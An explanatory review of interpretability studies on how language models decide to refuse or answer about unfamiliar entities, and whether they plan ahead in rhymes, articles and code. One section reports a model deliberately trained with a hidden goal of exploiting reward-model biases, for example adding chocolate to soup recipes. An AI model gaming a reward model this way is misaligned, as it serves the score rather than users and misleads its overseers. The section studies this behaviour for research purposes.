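To test the account, the team promoted the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin prompt. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt had a weaker effect. Haiku sometimes replied with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to produce a refusal, even though these features support the apology in the Batkin graph. Perhaps the "known answer" features were still suppressing the apology, or perhaps the support for "Basketball" was too strong. The interventions also had to be large relative to the features' ordinary activations, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The experiments are good evidence for the direction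 of the influence but provide little evidence of its normal size.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related features in Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders and break down the activations at one layer into features. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features responded almost only to known entities, or almost only to unknown ones, across all four types. The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while its "known" counterpart was active on the correct names.

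The researchers then asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, while adding the "known" direction lowered it only slightly. In Haiku, the "known" side had the clearer effect, so the two models may implement the override differently, but the features and methods differ too much to be sure. The vectors added to Gemma were also large, about twice the length of the residual vector.

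In another experiment in the same study, Ferrando and colleagues changed Gemma's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This removes a signal instead of adding an unusually strong one, so it is better evidence that Gemma relies on the signal in ordinary use.

They also found that the signal affects the answer as well as the refusal. In Gemma, certain attention heads fetch facts from the position of the entity's name. Adding the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was known, and adding the "known" direction made them attend more. The strengths of the refusal and the answer are therefore not independent, since a single judgement about familiarity can strengthen one and weaken the other.

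### A familiar name without a known answer

This arrangement works as long as the model knows the relevant facts about the people it recognises. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors, Haiku said it could not confidently name one.

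On the Batson prompt, as on the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the "known answer" features the team had identified were. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Haiku invented a paper, and the effect grew as they increased the activation.

In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, but more weakly. They inhibited the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features. When the researchers substantially suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became stronger and Haiku eventually refused. The familiar name seems to have partly switched off the default refusal.

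The Karpathy error looks like a shortcut. The model should answer only if it can recall a paper by him, but it seems to use the familiarity of his name as a proxy. Once it doesn't decline, it has to produce some title, and a famous deep learning paper is a sensible guess. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuits that determine whether the model treats a question as answerable may differ from those that compute the answer.

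The intervention shows that the "known answer" features held back the refusal, but not that the name alone had activated them. To test this, one could ask Haiku several questions about Karpathy, only some of which it can answer. If the features are equally active for all the questions, they respond to the name. If they are more active for the questions Haiku can answer, they carry at least some information about the particular fact.

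A model may also contain better information than it uses. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, had answered instead of refusing. They found a feature that is typically active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Before the answer began, this feature distinguished later errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This result is only a correlation, and the signal is too weak for a model to rely on it alone.

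### A small model with the opposite default

Declining is not the default in every model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and declined 147. Kazei found one feature, among 32,768 sparse autoencoder features, that promotes the opening words of a refusal, but no comparable feature for wrong answers. Kazei interprets this to mean that Qwen attempts an answer by default and that declining is the special state.

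All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mention a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, Qwen was wrong about two thirds of the time and never declined. So it seems to respond to obvious signs that it might get the answer wrong, and to miss less obvious ones. But the year can't be the whole explanation, because among questions about the later events, a probe on the activations separated refusals from wrong answers 9.6 percentage points better than the best classifier given only the question.

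Kazei's steering results also bear on how much a graph for one token can explain. Steering Qwen towards refusal made 97% of the answers that had been wrong open with typical refusal words, such as "As of", but only 30% of them became refusals. In the others, Qwen went on to give an answer. Steering the other way left at least 93% of correct answers correct. The direction therefore mainly controls how the response opens. Lindsey and colleagues' Batkin graph likewise explains the first token of the apology. An opening like "I apologize" probably commits a model more firmly to declining than "As of" does, but the graph doesn't show this.

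### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

A response often comes from both a shortcut and a fuller computation, although the Karpathy case might suggest that it comes from only one. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital, or it could use a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

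In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features, which they had taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", even though "Dallas" was still in the prompt and its direct connection to "Austin" was presumably still present. In this prompt, the two-step route can therefore override the shortcut, at least at the intervention strengths the researchers used. Replacements whose features did not represent a US state needed a stronger injection.

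Both routes lead to the correct answer, so Haiku's ordinary output can't show how much each contributes. A question on which they disagree would be more informative, such as "What is the capital of the country containing Dallas?" The association with Dallas would still favour "Austin", while the two-step computation would favour "Washington".

### Why one model put chocolate in soup

The shortcut can also have the stronger influence. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Companies often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The altered model was trained on fictional research about the biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and it learned to exploit them. It was trained directly to exploit some of these biases, including the one for chocolate.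 It also exploited others that appeared only in the fictional research, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to produce whatever reward models score highly.

A feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 short dialogues the team tested, whatever their topic. When the same texts lacked the dialogue format, it was active in only one of them. The feature is therefore on by default in the assistant role, like the "can't answer" features in Haiku.

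When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, this model answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from features unrelated to reward models or chocolate, such as those for herbs and aromatics. The general tendency contributed through the bias features, which promoted "chocolate" both directly and through features for baking ingredients, but this pathway was quite weak. Direct training had apparently created a fixed link from recipes in general to chocolate.

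Even so, steering against the bias features changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables". A weak contribution can decide the outcome when two answers are nearly tied. But this steering pushes features below zero, which does more than remove their usual contribution, so this result doesn't show whether the model would still have said "chocolate" if the bias features had just been inactive.

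The general pathway mattered more for a bias the model was never directly trained on. In one test, the model added an unrequested verse about its own poem. Inhibiting the bias features lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. So a model can show two biases from the same list, one mostly through a specific habit and the other largely through something closer to a goal.

### What it means for a pathway to be outvoted

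Lindsey and colleagues write that the pathway for naming a sport is "outvoted" by the one for the apology. In the simplest sense, each pathway adds to the logit of its own response, and the response with the larger total becomes more probable. If $c_{s \to r}$ is what source $s$ contributes to the refusal and $c_{s \to a}$ what it contributes to an answer, then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{answer})} = \sum_s \left(c_{s \to r} - c_{s \to a}\right)$$

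Ameisen and colleagues give a clear example of such voting in their smaller 18-layer model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 65%. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote basketball, football and other sports. The name activates basketball features, which promote "basketball" and lower the logit of "football". Removing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features changed the output substantially but affected the other group much less. The two pathways are therefore largely independent, and their contributions combine at the output.

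There is a good argument for calling this weighing, since a pair of scales also only adds up what lies on each side. Addition can even be the ideal way to combine evidence. By Bayes' theorem, if pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, the log odds of two hypotheses are the prior log odds plus one term for each piece. A default in favour of declining could serve as the prior, because a model can't answer most questions about arbitrary names, and recognising a name would be evidence that it can answer this one.

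The argument against counting added votes as weighing options is that even a lookup of which word follows which ends in summed logits. The negative link from basketball to football looks more like competition, but it contributes the same amount whether football has strong support or none. If adding votes were enough, every transformer would weigh its options on every token, and saying that a particular model does so would not distinguish it from any other.

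The third test, whether each option's strength depends on the relevant reasons, is more discriminating. As an invented example, suppose the score for refusing is $4 - k$, where $k$ is how familiar the name is, and the score for answering is $2 + f$, where $f$ is how well the model recalls the fact.

| Question | k | f | Refuse | Answer | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name, fact unknown | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
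| Famous name, fact known | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Familiar name, fact unknown | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Unfamiliar name, fact known | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.27 |

The last two rows have the same probability of refusing, although the model should decline in one and answer in the other, because the sum counts familiarity as knowledge. This model passes the fourth test in every row, since the option with the higher score is always more likely to be chosen. It fails the third because one of the scores is based on the wrong reason, much as Haiku's apparently was in the Karpathy case.

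Haiku does reasonably well on the first test with the Batkin prompt, because features for naming a sport and for declining were active together. But the option that lost was a general readiness to name a sport rather than a specific answer, since the model named a random sport when the researchers suppressed the refusal by promoting the "known answer" features. Haiku does worse with the Jordan prompt, where the override weakens or removes the refusal before the model selects its output. It passes the second test more easily, because the interventions changed which response it gave.

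The gradual effect in the Batson prompt is what we would expect under the fourth test, but it would also occur if the "known answer" features simply suppressed the refusal. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by strengthening only the features for naming a sport in the Batkin prompt and leaving the "known answer" features alone. Haiku should then start to name a sport if it adds up the support for each response, but keep refusing if only the "known answer" features can suppress the refusal.

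It also matters where in the model the contributions to an answer combine. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a prompt asked Haiku to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". Separate pathways promoted the individual letters, and their contributions combined only in the output probabilities. The graph contained no internal representation of the whole word, and Haiku had about a 10% chance of garbling it, for example as "BOMBO". Later computation could respond to the word "bomb" only after Haiku had written it. Similarly, if the contributions to a model's different options combine only in the final logits, no earlier step can use the fact that the decision was close.

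## Tests of planning ahead in open-weight models

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet about the carrot, features for possible last words were active at the line break and shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. Outside researchers can't repeat this experiment, because Anthropic has not released Haiku's parameters. Four studies have looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models, and their conclusions at first seem to contradict each other.

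In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in all 23 models they tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found only one model, of 14 tested, that uses rhyme information at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen report that even a model with 14 billion parameters rarely plans several tokens ahead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku's couplet to a much smaller model, which found a rhyme without planning it.

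The teams disagree mostly because they intervened at different points in the text and required different changes before calling the result planning. In a couplet, planning forward means choosing the rhyme by the end of the first line, and planning backward means also choosing the earlier words of the second line to lead up to it.

### Where models read the rhyme from

Maar and colleagues tested ten rhyme families, such as words rhyming with "night". For each family they had 105 first lines, most of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used 85 to compute steering vectors and 20 for testing. To switch a model from one family to another, they added a difference-of-means vector, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token before the model wrote its second line. They tried the last word of the first line and the line break after it, at every layer, and kept the combination that worked best. The steered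 lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the original one, except in two small models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

Steering worked at the last word in every model, usually in the lower layers. At the line break, it had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Changing the rhyme by steering activations at the last word of the first line is fairly weak evidence of planning. In the lower layers, those activations probably represent little more than the word itself. If the line ends in "brick" and researchers push its representation towards words like "pain", the effect is similar to editing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should then rhyme with "pain", even if it refers back to the first line only when it has to produce the rhyme. Steering that works at the line break is more informative, because a line break has no sound and the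 model must have copied the rhyme there.

Ma and Rui tested the two positions separately with activation patching, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used five pairs of prompts, such as a pair whose first lines end in "fright" and "fear", and sampled 20 completions per pair. The table gives the share of completions that used the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at one position.

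| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The low figures at the line break are strong evidence against a plan being stored there. The replacement overwrote everything the model had stored at that position, so unlike a feature-based method, it could not miss a plan for lack of the right feature.

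When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word had a large effect in the early layers, but this effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At the same depth, the effect of patching the line break rose, peaking at 0.63 at layer 33. They call this a handoff. The peak estimate comes from only five prompt pairs, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78 and individual values from 0.40 to 0.90. A check with steering vectors used far more data and found the same pattern, with success rates of 0.85 to 0.95 at the line break between layers 30 and 40.

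They also looked for the attention heads that carry rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. They first ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's activations replaced, and recorded each head's output at the line break. They then ran the original prompt again, replacing only the outputs of a few heads with the recorded ones, so any change in the rhyme must have come from the rhyme word through those heads. The five heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word redirected 57% of completions. That is about 90% of the 63% peak, though this estimate is rough because its interval extends past 100%. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

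The other large models also encode the rhyme at the line break but don't use it. Ma and Rui compared their probes' accuracy at the line break with their accuracy at the first token the model generated after it. The line break's advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion, and it was clearly above zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. But in ordinary text, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

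In prose, Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when they replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to another animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

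Maar and colleagues largely agree with Ma and Rui on the position of the rhyme. Both teams found that the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B and has little or no effect in the Qwen3 and Llama models. The only other model that Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break was Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

Even Gemma-3-27B can get the rhyme from either the rhyme word or the line break. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to one of them, but rhymed badly when they blocked both. In Gemma-2-9B, they found two attention heads that read from both positions while the model writes the second line. In four example couplets, setting these heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced 59 to 93% of steering's effect on the choice of the next word.

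### Whether the second line prepares for the rhyme

Ma and Rui's patching experiment measured only the final rhyme. The prompts they list already include the first few words of the second line, so the model could not choose those words to fit the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it, as did Hanna and Ameisen.

Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" as the second. If the planned rhyme had influenced the earlier words, "And stood for years, enduring every" should lead to a word that rhymes with "trick" unusually often, even without the first line. All 23 models produced a word in the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines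 that had been steered toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates, so the steering had also affected the earlier words.

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines of couplets, covering 43 topics. The largest model produced an exact rhyme in about 60% of cases, and a rhyme that at least matched the vowel in about 80%. Attribution graphs for the successful couplets suggested that the larger models begin the second line with little planning. Late in the second line, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy features for its sound, which then promote rhyming words.

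The researchers tested this account by changing the strength of the near-end features. Multiplying them by five early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes a model rhymed several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features reduced the larger models' rhyming accuracy to below 20%, although the lines remained fluent. These models apparently look up the rhyme when they reach the end of the line.

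Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning in the couplets by suppressing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strongly activating those for another rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain.

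But the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to produce. The researchers removed the last word from the original and steered versions of each line, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both versions. When they stopped steering, it completed nearly 60% of the steered lines with the original rhyme. The first line was therefore still the main influence on the last word, whatever the model had written in between.

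The researchers did find hints of planning over short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active in Qwen-3-14B slightly early, such as a feature for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in fragments of children's stories, the model sometimes produced whole phrases like "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

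### How "accountant" produces "an"

The clearest evidence for backward planning comes from the much simpler task of choosing "a" or "an" after a prompt such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Hanna and Ameisen tested models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 requiring "a" and 105 requiring "an". All the models usually got "a" right. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only those with at least 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an" when they should.

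In the graph for Qwen-3-14B, features for accounting are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". The accounting features seem to represent the word in any context, and the model uses them one word early, so they aren't special planning features.

The team then intervened on the features for the planned word. When they set these features to zero in examples that a model had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in examples that a model had got wrong, it rose sharply. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which have a similar circuit but often don't activate it strongly enough. Multiplying random features did not have this effect.

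Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a". This makes sense because "a" is far more common than "an" in English, so a model can write it by default without information about the next noun. The plan matters mainly when the model has to write "an" instead.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the vector for "accountant" raises the logit of "an" directly, by pointing partly in the direction of that output, without any intermediate steps. When they strengthened the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, the effect became much weaker and hurt performance as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore run through other features, such as those for saying "an".

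In a second task, models had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" or "are" and then a number. The smallest models usually wrote "are" even when one dog remained, and then correctly wrote "1". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result one word earlier. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always correctly chose "is", and suppressing or strengthening the features for "1" had effects similar to those for "accountant".

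Models did much worse on a Spanish version, in which the article "el" or "la" has to match the gender of the next noun. No model wrote "la" in more than about 60% of the cases that required it. The researchers found few features for the planned noun, and changing them made little difference. A model that plans in one grammatical context can evidently fail to plan in a very similar one. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan case by case, wherever planning reduces training loss enough.

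Maar and colleagues ran a related test using questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". At the end of the question, they steered each model towards the other noun, which shifted the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23. This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's, because a small model might raise the probability of "an" a little when it predicts "eye" and still write "a" most of the time. Such a model would show planning on Maar and colleagues' test but get the article wrong on Hanna and Ameisen's.

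The noun pairs are also a problem because one noun in each pair takes "a" and the other "an", so the steering vector might contain information about the article as well as the noun. A small follow-up experiment with Gemma-3-27B partly addresses this. The model was told that 4 of 7 keys were lost and asked how many were left. Steering from "3" towards "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number and not just the verb. This example worked unusually well, though. Across the test questions, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

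### Planning and improvisation in the same model

Nainani and colleagues wanted criteria that apply to any task and to plans of any length. Suppose a model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write token $y_m$. They say that it is planning for $y_m$ if a sparse autoencoder feature at an earlier position meets two conditions:

1. The feature encodes the future token. When the researchers apply the unembedding matrix to the feature's output direction, $y_m$ is among the top-ranked tokens.
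2. The feature influences what comes before that token. Subtracting the feature changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

They call it improvisation if a feature promotes $y_m$ but affects the output only immediately before the model writes $y_m$. They label a case "can't say" if the future token already appears in the prompt or the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

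They applied these criteria to Haiku's carrot couplet in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no group of features met both conditions at any point in the line. The features that promoted "habit" became causally relevant only at the last word.

The team then tried to classify the first 60 tasks that the model solved correctly from a standard benchmark of short Python problems. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not assign the other 36 to either. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It had written `sorted(marks` and was about to add a comma, followed by `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature for the "1", which comes eight tokens after the comma, was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the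 comma, and the program failed its test.

The 13 cases show that planning over several tokens occurs in a fairly small model. They don't show how common it is, since the method left most tasks unclassified. The negative result for the couplet is weaker than Ma and Rui's negative results, because it depends on the autoencoders having features for the planned word. Those autoencoders covered only the MLP outputs and came from the base version of the model, before instruction tuning.

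The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a planning ability the base model already has. This may be right, but the lower planning score could also mean that those tasks are harder. The comparison included only tasks that the instruction-tuned model had solved, so its perfect scores were guaranteed.

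### What the disagreement is about

The four studies applied different standards to the couplets and coding tasks:

| Study | Where the team intervened | What had to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Rhyme word or line break, whichever worked better | The rhyme, and how well the second line alone predicts it | Planning in all 23 models |
| Ma and Rui | Rhyme word and line break separately | The rhyme only | Line break used in 1 of 14 models |
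| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The rhyme, and how easily the new words lead to it | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Earlier positions where a feature for the future token is active | The next token, a token in between and the future token | No planning in the couplet, planning in 13 of 60 coding tasks |

Almost every model that can rhyme will pass if changing the representation of the rhyme word is enough to show planning, but most of the open-weight models fail if the rhyme has to be stored at the line break and used from there. These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things.

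Maar and colleagues found backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3, where Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it in couplets. The disagreement probably comes from their methods. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the second line was the only clue to the rhyme, and even a slight bias towards the right ending would score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the rhyme and tested whether the new words made the rhyme easier to reach. That test could easily fail to detect a slight bias, especially since their automatic search missed some of the rhyme features.

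The regeneration test might also detect a shared theme rather than planning. Words like "night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound. A steering vector computed from lines that end in such words could make the second line about light, and the line would then tend to end in "light" even if the model had not planned that ending. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, steering towards this rhyme changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". Researchers could separate theme from sound by computing the vector from rhyming words with unrelated meanings and testing it on other words with the same rhyme.

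The goal of ending on a rhyme also puts little constraint on the earlier words, because almost any sentence can be made to end in some word that rhymes with "night". The goal of saying "accountant" requires "an" right before it. This difference may explain why backward planning is easier to find when the goal strictly limits the next word.

### Looking up the rhyme as a response to a cue

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to get their rhymes directly from the last word of the first line, and they don't appear to rely on a plan stored at the line break. This is cue-driven behaviour, in which a conspicuous item in the text determines the response.

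The sound of the first line's last word should decide the rhyme, so relying on it is not a shortcut like the one behind Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy, where the familiar name was only a proxy for knowledge.

Even in poetry, a model can respond to a cue, such as a word's spelling, rather than to the reason words rhyme, which is their pronunciation. "Tear" rhymes with "fear" when it means a teardrop and with "bear" when it means a rip. A model that responds only to the spelling would rhyme both in the same way, while one that uses the rest of the line to determine the pronunciation would not, even if it looked up the word at the last moment. Whether a model responds to the right reason is therefore a separate question from how early it does so.

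### Whether a plan implies that the model compared rivals

None of the definitions of planning requires more than one candidate. In the accountant example, the description activates features for one profession that promote the right article. This is good evidence that the option affects the output and that the option's strength depends on a relevant reason, namely the description of the job. But Hanna and Ameisen don't report features for a rival profession, so the example doesn't pass the first test, which requires two options at once.

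The competition in this circuit is between the plan and the default article, "a". When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fail, features for the planned word are too weak to overcome the preference for "a", and strengthening them makes "an" more likely. This fits the fourth test, which requires the outcome to depend on relative strength. Still, the model is choosing between two forms of an article, and the preference for "a" mostly reflects how common it is.

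A model that stores a rhyme isn't necessarily holding rival options. It could represent the sound "-ight", which fits dozens of words, without activating any of those words. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two specific words, "night" and "light", after a first line ending in "tight". They could change the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. At the end of the first line, these models could therefore mostly be representing how the next line should end, without having settled on a particular word.

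The most direct evidence for rival plans comes from one of Nainani and colleagues' programming tasks, which was to compute the $n$-th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The base version of Gemma-2-2B had features for a future "2", which appears in this formula, and for a future minus sign. It wrote the incorrect formula $1+2(n-1)$, but when the researchers suppressed the minus sign features, it wrote the correct one. They describe the two as competing plans.

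The two plans are not clearly rivals, however, because the incorrect formula also contains a "2", so the features for "2" could have been part of the same wrong plan as the minus sign. Suppressing the minus sign would then have blocked that formula, and the model might have worked out the correct one only afterwards. A better test would check whether features for something that occurs only in the correct formula, such as the division by 6, were already active when the model was about to write the wrong one. Even if they were, the experiment removed the winning option instead of gradually weakening it, so it can't distinguish between two plans competing and one serving as a backup for the other.

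A model could also compare options without planning. When Gemma-2-2B improvised the ending "a crunchy habit", the circuit for the last word contained features for its sound and others for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues tentatively hypothesize that the two kinds of cue combine at the last moment. If so, both sound and meaning supported "habit", whereas Anthropic's researchers traced the candidates in Haiku only to the rhyme. The improvising model may do at least as well as the planning one on the third test, which is whether an option's strength depends on the relevant reasons. We don't know whether the improvising model also had a rival ending active.

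Maar and colleagues' questions are a promising way to look for rival plans. Some strongly suggested one noun, while others were neutral between two, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale". Steering changed the answers more easily on the neutral questions. We would expect this if the model represented both nouns and wrote the more strongly represented one, since the same amount of steering should matter more when they are nearly tied. It would also happen if the model represented only a vague category, such as large animals, until it had to write a noun.

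To decide between these explanations, researchers could look for features for both animals at the end of a neutral question and suppress each in turn. The model's choice of "a" or "an" would show which animal was ahead before the model named it. They could then add a fact that favours one animal, such as that it lives on land, and check whether its features become stronger. They could also gradually strengthen the "elephant" features in a question the model would otherwise answer with "whale". If the model selects by relative strength, the article should switch from "a" to "an" at about the point where the "elephant" features become stronger than the "whale" features.

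## Whether models keep track of continuations they do not produce

Maar and colleagues' question about an endangered mammal did not settle whether a model represents both "elephant" and "whale" or only some vague large animal. This is easier to study with puzzles that have exactly two correct answers, because the experimenter knows in advance what the model could have written instead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call a planner "branch-aware" if it keeps track of several possible futures. They built two-answer puzzles and measured how much a model's internal state has in common with the answer it doesn't give.

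### Two correct paths and a decoy

Each puzzle is a network of numbered nodes, which the model receives as a shuffled list of connected pairs. The model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. In a simplified puzzle with the connections 1–9, 7–2, 9–5, 1–3, 3–7 and 5–2, both "1 9 5 2" and "1 3 7 2" are correct. The real puzzles also contain side branches and at least one decoy, a path from node 1 that is as long as the correct ones but doesn't end at node 2. The correct paths and the decoys share no intermediate nodes. A correct path has two intermediate nodes in the short puzzles and four in the long ones. All nodes except 1 and 2 get new random numbers in every puzzle, so the model can't learn that certain numbers belong together.

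The models were small transformers, built like GPT-3 Small and trained on 16 million puzzles of each length. Some learned to predict only the next token, while others also had to predict the token after it.

### Measuring what the state shares with an unused answer

Before the model writes anything, its activations on a short puzzle come to about 590,000 numbers. It would be impractical to estimate directly how such a large object relates to a path. The researchers therefore trained a second network to replace all these numbers with one of 256 codes, chosen so that it could reconstruct the activations from the code as well as possible. Another network gave each path one of 512 codes. If $z$ is the code for the state and $a$ the code for the unused correct path, their mutual information is

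$$I(Z;A) = \sum_{z}\sum_{a} p(z,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,a)}{p(z)\,p(a)}$$

The fraction is the ratio of how often two codes occur together to how often they would by chance. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

Suppose each puzzle has two equally good paths, and the one the model doesn't take runs through node 5 in half of the puzzles and node 6 in the other half. The state has only two possible codes, P and Q, and these invented numbers show how often each combination occurs:

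| State code | Unused path through 5 | Unused path through 6 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the state were independent of the unused path, each of the four cells would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is therefore $0.9\log_2(0.45/0.25) + 0.1\log_2(0.05/0.25)$, or about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the node could always be read from the code, and 0 if the code gave no information about the node.

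The model has read all the connections in the puzzle, so its state might share some information with any path. The decoy is a control for this. If the decoy also runs through one of two nodes, and the state code matches the right node in only 70% of puzzles, the mutual information with the decoy is 0.12 bits. The state then shares about 4.5 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report this ratio for only the puzzles that the model solved.

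### How much of the unused path remains

| Puzzles | Training | Puzzles solved | Information about unused path relative to decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 92% | 7.60 ± 0.78 |
| Short | Next two tokens | 88% | 6.29 ± 0.17 |
| Long | Next token | 60% | 1.45 ± 0.01 |
| Long | Next two tokens | 85% | 1.82 ± 0.27 |

All four ratios are above 1, so the state before the answer contains more information about the unused path than about the decoy. The ratios are much lower for the long puzzles. Of the two models for long puzzles, the more accurate one has the higher ratio, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that a model that solves the task more reliably keeps richer information about alternatives. But this comparison includes only two models, and their ratios differ by little more than one standard deviation.

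The drop from short to long puzzles is also hard to interpret, because part of it may come from a change in method. For short puzzles, the researchers compared the state with a single code for the whole path. For long ones, they measured the information about each node separately and took the average. They also summarised the state from only some of the layers.

Only relative comparisons within one setting are meaningful, according to the paper. Mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes, which is 8 bits for 256 codes, and the compression discards a lot of information. Eight bits aren't enough to identify one short path, since there are 650 possible pairs of intermediate nodes. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute amounts. Sharing 0.76 bits with the unused path and 0.1 bits with the decoy gives a ratio of 7.6, but so does sharing 0.0076 and 0.001 bits.

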